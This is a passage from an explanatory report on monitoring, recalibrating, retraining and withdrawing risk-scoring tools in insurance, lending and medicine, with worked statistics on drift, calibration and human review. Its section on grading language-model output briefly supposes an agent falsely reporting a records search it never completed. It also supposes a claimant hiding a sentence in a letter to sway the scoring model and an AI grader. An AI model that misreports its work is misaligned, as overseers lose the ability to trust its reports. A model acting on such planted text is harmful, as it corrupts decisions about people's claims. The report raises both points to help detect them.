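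Banks also check whether the overall mix of cases has changed, often with the population stability index (PSI). This compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share in the reference period:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the share in band *i* during the reference period, *aᵢ* is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a lender's applicants were 50% low risk, 30% medium and 20% high, and are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

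| Band | Reference | Now | Difference | ln(now / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

ListenData's tutorial *Population Stability Index and Characteristic Analysis* (2015) gives the customary rules that a value under 0.1 means no change and that a lender should ideally stop using the model at 0.2 or more. The lender's value of 0.063 therefore indicates no change. But the high-risk band has grown by half, and if every application in it goes to an underwriter, the underwriters have 50% more work. It would be sensible to track the size of that band directly as well.

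The customary limits also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about

(*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*)

where *B* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With three bands and 10,000 applicants in each period, that is 0.0004, so a value of 0.063 is certainly a real change. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each period, it is 0.18, close to the level at which the lender should supposedly abandon the model.

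Even a perfectly measured PSI covers only what is in the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a debt-collection scorecard whose inputs may stay stable while inflation or higher interest rates make borrowers less able to pay. Conversely, an insurer that expands into a new region may see a large change in its inputs while its tool stays as accurate as before. Input checks can therefore give an early warning, but outcomes are needed to tell whether the tool's error rate has changed.

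Some methods try to estimate performance without waiting for outcomes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes one that summarises new patients' data, such as their average risk score, and uses a regression to predict how well calibrated the model is. This could be useful when outcomes take years to appear. But it presumably relies on past links between inputs and calibration, so it could miss a change in the outcome that doesn't affect the inputs.

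### Checking the outcomes

Once the insurer knows the outcomes, it can calculate the tool's sensitivity (the share of frauds it flagged) and its positive predictive value. A fall in positive predictive value could mean that the tool has got worse or just that fraud has become rarer.

Calibration needs its own check. A standard method fits this line to recent cases:

ln(odds of a bad outcome) = *α* + *β* × ln(odds according to the score)

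The odds are the probability of a bad outcome divided by the probability of a good one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the intercept *α* is 0 and the slope *β* is 1.

- The intercept shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. (Analysts usually hold the slope at 1 when they estimate it.) In the earlier example, where the base rate of fraud fell from 2% to 1%, a model that had been well calibrated would have an intercept of about −0.7, and a claim scored at 14% would really have a 7.5% chance of being fraudulent.
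- The slope shows whether the scores are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, 75% of the cases scored at 90% turn out bad, and so do 25% of those scored at 10%.

Overall figures can hide a failure in one group. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may remain accurate overall while it deteriorates at one hospital, in one group of patients or on one generation of devices. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 200 frauds involve motorcycles, and the tool's sensitivity for motorcycle claims falls from 80% to 40%. Its overall sensitivity falls only from 80% to 76%.

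### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that show how far it would normally vary by chance. A plain monthly chart can catch a sudden collapse but often misses a small, lasting change, because each month looks only slightly bad. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in a 1954 paper, solves this by adding up the small deviations.

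A popular version by Steiner and colleagues can test whether the odds of a bad outcome have doubled compared with what the scores imply. It keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each case with score *p*, the total changes as follows:

- If the outcome was bad, add ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*).
- If it was not, subtract ln(1 + *p*).
- If the total is now below zero, reset it to zero.

For a case scored at 10%, a bad outcome adds 0.60 to the chart's running total and a good one subtracts 0.10. If the scores are right, one such case in ten turns out badly, so the total falls slightly on average and keeps returning to zero. If the odds of a bad outcome have doubled, 18% of these cases turn out badly and the total climbs by about 0.03 per case on average. With an alarm limit of 3, the chart would detect the doubling after several dozen such cases on average. If nothing had changed, it would raise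 a false alarm about once in several hundred cases. The insurer would need a second chart to detect a fall in the odds.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) generalises this version into a chart designed to show whether and when a model lost its calibration. Knowing the date narrows the search for a cause. If the change began in the week of a software update, the update is the obvious thing to check.

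### How many cases are enough

Rare outcomes make every one of these measures imprecise. If a tool's measured sensitivity is *s* and the sample contains *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

A measured sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points either way with 50 true cases and about 5.5 points with 200, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Only true cases count toward sensitivity, so at a base rate of 2% the insurer must process 2,500 claims to get 50 frauds and 10,000 to get 200.

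Comparing two periods is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. If the insurer measures sensitivity in two quarters with 200 frauds each, the margin on the difference is about 8 points. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 75%, the insurer could not reliably tell whether the tool had got worse or the change was due to chance. For the 20 motorcycle frauds, the margin is about 18 points even in a single quarter.

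*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool. Its AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. A manager who saw only the worst stretch might have concluded that the tool was failing. To judge whether the dip was real or due to chance, the manager would need to know how many cases there were.

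A small hospital can't avoid this problem by checking more often, because that divides the same cases into smaller groups. It can combine several months of data, which delays any warning, or pool its results with other hospitals that use the same tool. Pooling gives a more precise average but can hide a fault that only one hospital has.

### Late outcomes

A lender that defines default as falling seriously behind within 12 months has to wait a year to learn how all the loans it made in a given month turned out. If its model began to fail in January 2026, the first complete monthly results to show this will arrive in January 2027, after the lender has used a faulty model for a year. Banks rely heavily on input checks because of this delay.

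Lenders can also use early signs of default, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but an economic shock may change how these signs relate to default. Lenders also have to compare loans of the same age. Newer loans have had less time to default, so a simple count of defaults will make them look safest.

In fraud detection, the easy cases often close first. An investigator may clear an honest claim after one phone call but need months to prove a real fraud. The positive predictive value of last month's flags will then look too low until the slow cases close. A fair comparison would use figures from the reference period at the same stage, for instance 30 days after the flag.

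### Outcomes that nobody records

The insurer never investigates unflagged claims, so the tool's measured sensitivity is 100% however many cases it misses. The insurer can estimate the misses only by investigating a random sample of the claims the tool passed.

Estimating how many frauds the tool misses requires investigating many unflagged claims. The 8,860 unflagged claims contain 40 frauds, or about one in 220. If the insurer investigates 500 of them, it should expect to find two frauds and has a 10% chance of finding none. If it investigates 1,000 and finds five, its best estimate is 44 misses in total and a sensitivity of 78%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 61% and 92%. A sample of this size would reveal a very large drop in sensitivity but not a modest one.

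The insurer can learn somewhat more from the same effort by checking a larger fraction of the claims just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and weighting the results so that they represent all unflagged claims. It should still check some claims with very low scores, because any fraudulent claims made to look completely innocent will be among them.

This problem is more serious in some fields than in others. Hospitals usually learn about sepsis in patients the tool didn't flag, because those patients become visibly ill. Lenders have the reverse problem. They see the misses when approved applicants default, but selective labels hide the false alarms, because a lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

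Successful treatment also makes correct warnings look false, because it prevents the predicted outcome, so a control chart might raise an alarm about a model that works well. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) used simulations to study this problem, including how clinicians' trust in a tool affects whether monitoring can detect a decline. Hospitals should record what treatment followed each warning, since a change in outcomes could come from the model or from the care.

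### What override rates reveal

Override rates are easy to measure and available immediately, months before outcomes are known. A sudden jump after a software update is a good reason to look for a fault. A wide gap between reviewers can also reveal a problem. If an insurer assigns claims at random, and one investigator overrides 40% of flags while another overrides 2%, they can't both be using the tool well.

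An override rate doesn't show whether the reviewers or the tool was right. Suppose investigators pay 400 of the 1,140 flagged claims without looking into them, an override rate of 35%. They may be good at recognising honest claims, or they may have too much work to investigate them all. A low rate is equally ambiguous, since reviewers may agree with an accurate tool or may have stopped thinking about its recommendations.

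The insurer can distinguish between these explanations by fully investigating a random 100 of the 400. About 14% of all flagged claims are fraudulent, so finding about 14 frauds in the sample would mean the investigators' choices were no better than chance, while finding two would mean they had information that the tool lacks.

This kind of analysis requires good records. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends logging the model version, the tool's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed it after seeing the output, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Recorded reasons can help identify a specific fault. For example, if many investigators write that a claim was a duplicate, the problem is probably in the data feed.

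### Grading the output of language models and agents

People in the financial industry say that generative AI and AI agents are straining traditional methods of validating models (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). One reason is that these systems produce text and actions as well as scores, and there may be no recorded outcome to show whether the text was right.

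An organisation can instead grade a sample of finished cases against written questions, such as whether every fact in the summary appears in the file and whether the score follows from the instructions. Only a random sample gives an unbiased error rate. Cases that led to complaints are also worth reading, but adding them to the sample would overstate the error rate.

A grader assessing an agent, which carries out a series of steps such as searching records and sending messages, also needs the log of those steps. The agent might report that it checked a claimant's repair history when the search had failed, and a grader who read only the final report would pass it.

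Human grading is slow, so organisations can use another language model as the grader. The grader's mistakes then distort the result. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a serious error, and the grading model catches 80% of these but also wrongly fails 5% of the good outputs. The measured error rate will be

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

which is more than three times the true rate. If true errors double to 4%, the measured rate rises only to 8%, so an alarming change looks like a small one.

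If the organisation knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − wrongful fail rate) / (catch rate − wrongful fail rate)

This gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2%. When errors are rare, though, a small mistake in the grader's assumed error rates can change the result a lot. If the organisation believed the grader wrongly failed 6% of good outputs instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 0.7%. To measure the grader's error rates, people have to grade some of the same outputs, including a random sample of those the grader passed. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, 100 outputs graded by people will include about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate the catch rate.

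Other grader errors are harder to correct with arithmetic. A grader built on the same model as the tool may make the same mistakes and so miss the errors that matter most. It may also give higher scores to long, confident answers. If a claimant hides a sentence in a letter to lower a risk score, that sentence could also influence a grader that reads the letter.

It also helps to run a fixed set of old cases through the system every week. The cases don't change, so a shift in their scores beyond the usual random variation points to a change in the model or its settings. The organisation should do the same for the grading model, because an update to it can make the tool's error rate appear to rise or fall.

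### How many organisations monitor their tools

Surveys suggest that monitoring is common but far from complete. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used a 2024 national survey that asked hospitals with predictive models how many of those models they had checked on local data. For most or all of their models, 66% of these hospitals had tested accuracy, 53% had tested for bias, and 53% monitored performance after deployment. About 47% did all three for most or all of their models, and 33% did none of these for most of their models, though some may have checked a few.

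Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on an earlier study of 2023 data, which found that hospitals using models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to test them locally than hospitals using them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as less risky.

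The number of tools to check is growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 share, and 69% used predictive AI. The paper doesn't measure local testing.

In finance, 88% of firms using AI in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported monitoring their models with measures such as accuracy and sensitivity. But 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely because other companies had built it. The 2026 edition of the survey, which about 100 firms completed, suggests that this dependence is now a serious obstacle to monitoring. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), third parties supplied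 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describes the practices of 13 banks that the European Central Bank supervises. Banks combined regular monitoring with expert review, but for fraud detection, few had automated validation tools or explicit procedures for what to do if the AI failed. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a paper by a British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found monitoring gaps and unclear accountability.

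The surveys and workshops rely on what organisations report about themselves, which probably makes monitoring look better than it is. A hospital that looks at a dashboard once a year and one that investigates every alarm could both say that they monitor their models.

### Does monitoring reduce errors?

There is little direct evidence that monitoring a risk tool in use reduces error. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found only limited mature evidence from AI systems in routine clinical care. The case for monitoring rests mostly on statistical reasoning and tests with simulated or past data.

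The 2022 study that simulated the effects of treatment also ran a CUSUM chart on real surgical data to track the calibration of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. When the model was left unchanged, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers continually retrained the model, it stayed well calibrated. This is good evidence that a control chart can detect a real change in a risk tool's calibration, but it doesn't show that a hospital would have responded well to the alarm or that patients would have benefited.

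The University of Michigan's 2021 study of the Epic sepsis model also gives some support for monitoring, since it found that a widely used tool was missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. But it was a single evaluation, so it supports testing a tool on local patients more than it supports continuous monitoring. A hospital group could provide better evidence by introducing monitoring at randomly chosen hospitals first, then comparing them with its other hospitals on how long faults lasted and how patients fared.

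## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a tool

When monitoring shows that a tool has got worse, the organisation has five main options. From the smallest intervention to the largest, they are:

| Option | What changes | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | How many cases the tool flags | Staff capacity or the cost of errors has changed |
| Recalibrate | The scores, but not their order | The tool ranks cases well, but its scores are too high, too low or too extreme |
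| Retrain | The weight the model gives each fact | Some facts have become better or worse evidence |
| Redesign | The label, the inputs or the type of model | The tool predicts the wrong thing or lacks important information |
| Suspend | Whether anyone uses the tool | The alternative does less harm, at least for now |

Retraining usually needs more data than recalibration because it may estimate hundreds of numbers rather than one or two. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction from blood tests, advises choosing a method based on the type of deterioration and the amount of new data. The method must also address the fault. Recalibration couldn't have fixed the American health care tool that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness, because the tool already predicted costs well.

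### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

If a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag every case whose risk is above 1/(1 + *m*). For a lender that considers a default nine times as bad as refusing a good borrower, the threshold is 10%. If defaults become more costly, the lender only has to lower the threshold. But this rule assumes the scores are well calibrated.

Logistic recalibration corrects the scores with the same line that analysts use to check them:

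ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *α* + *β* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the old score and *p*′ is the new one. Analysts estimate *α* and *β* from recent cases. They often fix *β* at 1 and estimate only *α*, which moves all the scores up or down together.

Suppose the lender's model predicts an average default rate of 4%, but only 2% of borrowers default. The shift in log-odds is about

*α* = ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.89 + 3.18 = −0.71

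The shift lowers a score of 10% to 5.2%, because its log-odds fall from −2.20 to −2.91. It lowers a score of 50% to 33%.

This calculation is exact only when all scores are equal. If 90% of borrowers score 1% and the other 10% score 31%, the average is 4%, but a shift of −0.71 lowers it only to 2.2%. The correct shift is −0.85, which software finds by fitting the line to individual cases.

Recalibration of this kind keeps the scores in the same order, so the lender could make the same decisions by keeping the old scores and raising the threshold from 10% to 18.5%. Its underwriters would still see scores about twice the real risk, though. Because the order doesn't change, recalibration also can't fix a tool that ranks cases badly. For example, shifting all the scores of the first Epic sepsis model would have left its AUC unchanged.

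*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* describes three ways of updating a model of complications after lung surgery for Chinese patients. The first changed only the intercept, from −2.465 to −3.119. The second also multiplied every coefficient by about 1.34. The third re-estimated every coefficient, and the one for open-chest surgery went from 0.497 to −0.917, so this type of operation now lowered a patient's predicted risk instead of raising it. That reversal could reflect a real difference between hospitals or chance variation in the sample. All three versions were adequately calibrated, and the AUC hardly changed, from 0.694 for the original model to 0.703 for the fully re-estimated one.

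### How much data retraining needs

The best evidence on this choice is Ma, Jia and Zhang's *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026). They trained a simple model on a 2015 survey of American high-school students. The model used 14 facts about each student, such as bullying and short sleep, to estimate whether the student had attempted suicide in the past year. When they applied it to four later surveys, up to 2023, it ranked students about equally well each time, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, but overestimated the average risk in three of them.

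The researchers updated the model with samples of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey, repeating each update 50 times. The samples of 250 typically included 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide, and retraining on them reduced the AUC by about 0.04. Recalibrating the intercept gave better rankings and more accurate probabilities than retraining in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 students, the recalibrated model met the researchers' criteria for good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for the retrained model. The model was already well calibrated in 2021, so updating it mostly added random error.

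Earlier studies support this. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, but retraining never did better than recalibration. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that, in a simulation without drift, the updated models were less well calibrated than the one left alone. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* found that, in a period when resistance was fairly stable, models performed similarly a year later whether they were left alone, updated or retrained.

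These results favour recalibration when new outcomes are scarce and the evidence the model uses still predicts outcomes in roughly the same way. If AI-generated pictures make photographs of damaged cars worthless as evidence that a claim is honest, an insurer has to reduce the weight its model gives to photographs, which shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't do.

### Schedules and triggers

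An organisation can retrain a model on a fixed schedule or wait for an alarm. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten schedules using 409,307 visits to a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia. The model estimated each child's chance of admission, and the researchers added these up to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day on average.

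| Retraining | Average error in beds per day | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining, with a difference of only 0.16 beds a day. Without retraining, the average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. The model retrained every three years ranked children as well as the weekly one, but its error in beds was more than twice as large, so most of the added error came from poor calibration. Recalibration might have prevented much of it, but the study compared only retraining schedules. Frequent retraining didn't add much noise, probably because the department had about 70,000 visits in a typical year.

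Triggers sound more efficient because they save retraining for when the model needs it. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared them with a schedule in 3,933 simulated runs. One trigger retrained the model when its recent error rate crossed a limit, and another when a statistical test detected a change in errors. All policies had the same cap on how often they could retrain. On artificial data, the models' accuracy after drift began was:

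| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule also did best on loans from the American lender LendingClub, with 70.4% accuracy against 66.7% for the error limit and 69.2% for the statistical test. The error-limit trigger often reacted to noise and used up its retrainings before the drift began. The statistical trigger often missed gradual drift because errors never rose suddenly. The triggers' apparent advantage under recurring drift could have been due to chance.

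The cap on retraining matters a lot because an organisation that could retrain easily would lose less from a false alarm. Williams and colleagues estimated that retraining their model would take about five minutes on powerful hardware, though testing and approving each version takes much longer. Dasari also assumed that every outcome was known immediately, which is impossible for loans. Delays would probably harm triggered retraining more than scheduled retraining. When a simple model adjusted itself slightly after every case, no policy was meaningfully better than never retraining.

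Scheduled retraining can also fail. In Dasari's simulation, only one retraining could run at a time, so when each took slightly longer than the scheduled interval, half of the planned retrainings never happened. A bank that plans to retrain monthly but needs six weeks to approve each version would retrain only every two months.

Using monitoring to decide when to update a model may work better than updating it on a fixed schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a learned policy that repeatedly decides whether to update a model or wait, based on performance, cost and late outcomes. The policy did better than common rules, including a fixed schedule that updated equally often. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a study in which Davis and colleagues monitored a model of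 kidney injury after a heart procedure for six years. They used the monitoring to decide when and how to update the model, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations. This gave better calibration than either leaving the model alone or retraining it every year.

A sensible compromise is to train a candidate model on a schedule but release it only if it beats the current one on recent cases. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often lack an updating strategy.

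### How retraining can make a tool worse

Retraining treats recorded outcomes as correct, including those the old tool influenced. Frequent retraining can compound the resulting errors, because each version learns from data that reflect what the previous one missed.

Recent data may also lack rare cases. If a particular kind of arson fraud occurs three times a year on average, a given quarter has a 47% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that quarter would have no examples of it to learn from. A lender that uses only the past three years of loans may have no recession in its data. The lender can keep older records, but some of the patterns in them will no longer hold.

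Retraining on a small sample can also arbitrarily change who gets flagged. When Ma and colleagues recalibrated the intercept, the highest-scoring 10% of students stayed essentially the same, but retraining changed the ranking, and the changes were most erratic with the smallest samples. If a school offered help to the top 10%, some students would gain or lose it by luck.

A more accurate model can lead to worse decisions if reviewers have learned to catch only the old one's errors. Suppose an insurer's old model makes 100 errors a quarter, 60 of them on motorcycle claims. Investigators know this and check those claims themselves, so only 40 errors get through. The new model makes 70 errors, all on other kinds of claims. Investigators trust it on those, so all 70 get through. The new model makes 30% fewer errors, but the number of wrong decisions rises by 75%. Before release, the insurer should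 look for cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and tell investigators about any pattern.

The old threshold may not suit the new model. Hospitals that refitted the second Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

### Getting better data and testing the new version

An organisation can get outcomes that the old tool didn't influence by randomly exempting some cases from its recommendations. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its tool recommends refusing 2,000 of them. The lender approves the other 8,000, plus a random 100 of the 2,000. If 400 of the 8,000 and 30 of the 100 default, the records show a default rate of 5.3%. But each of the 100 stands for 20 applicants, so the lender should give them a weight of 20. The corrected rate is

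(400 + 30 × 20) / 10,000 = 10%

The lender can correct for selective labels by using the same weights in retraining. This works because the lender chose the 100 at random, so they should be typical of the 2,000, unlike applicants an officer picked for a reason. The correction is still imprecise because the 30% default rate among the 100 has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Whether random exemptions are ethical depends on how much they could harm people. An insurer that investigates a few claims its tool would have passed wastes some time and annoys some honest customers. A hospital that hid sepsis alerts for random patients could let someone die. Hiding the alerts would be defensible only if doctors didn't know whether they helped, and if the study went through the same ethical review as any other medical trial.

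Before releasing a new model, an organisation can run it silently, recording its scores on live cases while reviewers see only the old model's scores. This can reveal a broken data feed or far too many flags before anybody acts on the new scores. An insurer comparing two fraud models only needs to investigate the claims on which they disagree, because a claim that both flag or both pass doesn't show which is better. Suppose each model flags 200 claims that the other passes. If 10 of the old model's 200 are fraudulent and 30 of the new model's are, the new model finds 20 more frauds for the same number of investigations.

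A staged release can show how reviewers react to the new scores, which a silent test can't. The new model might be used on a random 5% of claims, then 25%, then all of them. At a base rate of 2%, 5% of 10,000 claims contains only about 10 frauds. The first stage could reveal that the scores confuse investigators, but it would include too few frauds to detect a modest fall in sensitivity.

The organisation needs to be able to roll back to the old version after an update, so it should keep that version's thresholds, data feeds and instructions. Rolling back works well after a faulty update but is less useful if drift was the reason for updating, because the old model is still out of date. Rolling back also doesn't reverse decisions already made. An insurer, for example, needs a record of which version scored each claim to reopen the affected ones.

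### Changes approved in advance

In medicine, regulation can slow fixes to AI tools. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. A law passed in December 2022 allows an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can later make the changes it describes without another submission.

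FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain:

- A description of each planned change, such as retraining on new patients or supporting another make of scanner.
- The methods for making the change, including the data, the retraining process, the tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn about it.
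- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The changes must keep the device within its original intended use. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent version. Testing against the original helps catch gradual decline, since ten updates that each lower accuracy by one point would together lower it by ten points. If a version fails the agreed criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record it and not release the change. Plans can also cover updates that software makes automatically, though the FDA treats these as more complex.

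*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a type of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training and compared it with the previous version in subgroups of patients.

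An FDA-authorised plan allows a manufacturer to make the planned changes to a device but doesn't require them. The FDA does not count it as a deviation if the manufacturer decides against a change, so the device's performance can still drift for years.

The FDA's guidance is not binding. The agency finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 without references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group, an industry newsletter. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 (17%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), in which it encourages a common approach but acknowledges that some countries may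 not accept such plans. The same month, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale.

### When to withdraw a tool

An organisation should withdraw a tool when it leads to worse decisions than whatever would replace it. A tool can deteriorate a lot before that happens. In the earlier example where fraud became half as common, the insurer's tool found 80 frauds among 1,070 flagged claims, while picking the same number at random would have found about 11. If the false alarms do too much harm, the insurer can keep the tool and raise the threshold for flagging claims.

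Withdrawing a tool is better than repairing it when nobody can obtain a label that represents what the organisation cares about, or when the organisation can't observe enough outcomes to check that a repair worked. It may also be right to suspend a tool during a repair. If a hospital's data feed makes every patient on oxygen look healthy, staff should stop relying on the scores immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

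After withdrawing a tool, the organisation still has to make the decisions that the tool used to guide. An insurer with 10,000 claims a quarter would need about seven more full-time employees to spend 20 minutes on each claim. If it can't hire them, it could use an older version of the tool that still works, or a short checklist combined with random checks. Simple formulas have a long record of matching or beating experts, which suggests that a checklist will often be a better stopgap than unaided judgment. Staff should practise using the checklist before they need it.

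The insurer should keep recording outcomes during this period. The old tool will not influence these outcomes, and they could help to train its replacement, although the checklist and the staff will determine which claims get investigated.

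## How human review changes the error rate: arithmetic and controlled experiments

Human review changes individual decisions, whereas monitoring and retraining change the tool itself. Review can raise or lower the error rate, because a reviewer who corrects some of the tool's mistakes will also overrule some of its correct outputs.

### The override condition

Suppose a tool sorts cases into two groups, such as fraudulent and honest, and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer sees every output, and overrides wrong outputs with probability *c* and right ones with probability *f*. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one, so the share of correct final decisions is

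*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term counts the right outputs that the reviewer left alone, and the second counts the wrong outputs that the reviewer corrected. Without review the share would be *a*, so review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, or

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

To reduce errors, a reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one if the tool is right 90% of the time, and more than 49 times as likely if it is right 98% of the time.

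Take a reviewer who overrides half of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the right ones, a ratio of 10. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 95 | 59 |

The same reviewer slightly improves on the weaker tool and almost triples the errors of the better one.

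Human review reduces the error rate only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the table, 50 of 95 overrides are right with the weaker tool, and 10 of 59 with the better one. An organisation could check this by following the psychologist Paul Meehl's old suggestion to record how often experts are right when they announce an exception to the formula.

Accuracy stays at *a* if the reviewer accepts everything, and becomes *h* if the reviewer ignores the tool and decides alone with accuracy *h*. In the second case, if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, then *c* = *h* and *f* = 1 − *h*, and the formula reduces to *h*. To exceed both *a* and *h*, the reviewer has to override selectively, which requires some idea of when the tool is wrong.

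### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Most organisations review only the cases their tool flags. In the earlier example, the insurer's tool flagged 1,140 claims, of which 160 were fraudulent and 980 honest. Suppose investigators clear 70% of the honest claims and wrongly clear 10% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Tool alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 980 | 294 |
| Misses | 40 | 56 |
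| Total errors | 1,020 | 350 |

The investigators remove two-thirds of the errors, even though they are only 7 times as likely to clear an honest claim as a fraudulent one. Because only 14% of the claims the tool flags are fraudulent, review reduces errors whenever that ratio is above 0.16. Reviewers can easily improve on a tool with such a low positive predictive value.

But the number of misses rises from 40 to 56. Review can't find the 40 frauds among the unflagged claims, and each flagged fraud that investigators wrongly clear adds another miss. The insurer avoids 686 false alarms but misses 16 more frauds, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 43 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss probably isn't that much worse for insurance claims, but it could be for sepsis, where a miss can kill a patient and a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary blood test.

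Reviewing the unflagged claims too would be much harder to justify. The tool is right about 99.5% of them, so to reduce the total number of errors, the share of frauds investigators caught would have to be more than 220 times the share of honest claims they wrongly suspected. If they caught half of the 40 frauds but wrongly suspected 2% of the honest claims, they would find 20 frauds and create 176 false alarms.

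### Why reviewers miss errors and overrule correct outputs

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, lowers *c*. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two forms of it. In omission errors, people don't notice that the system has failed. In commission errors, they follow its output without considering information that contradicts it. A nurse makes an omission error by overlooking a patient's worsening breathing because no alert has sounded, and a commission error by starting treatment on an alert that the chart contradicts.

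The opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion, raises *f*. In early experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes gave its forecasts less weight, even when it still did better than the human alternative, according to the review in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). In other experiments, laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, so neither tendency is universal.

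Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number a person sees, can lower both *c* and *f*. An underwriter who would have estimated a risk of 30% from the file alone may settle on 70% after first seeing a score of 80%, which helps if the score is right and does harm if it is wrong.

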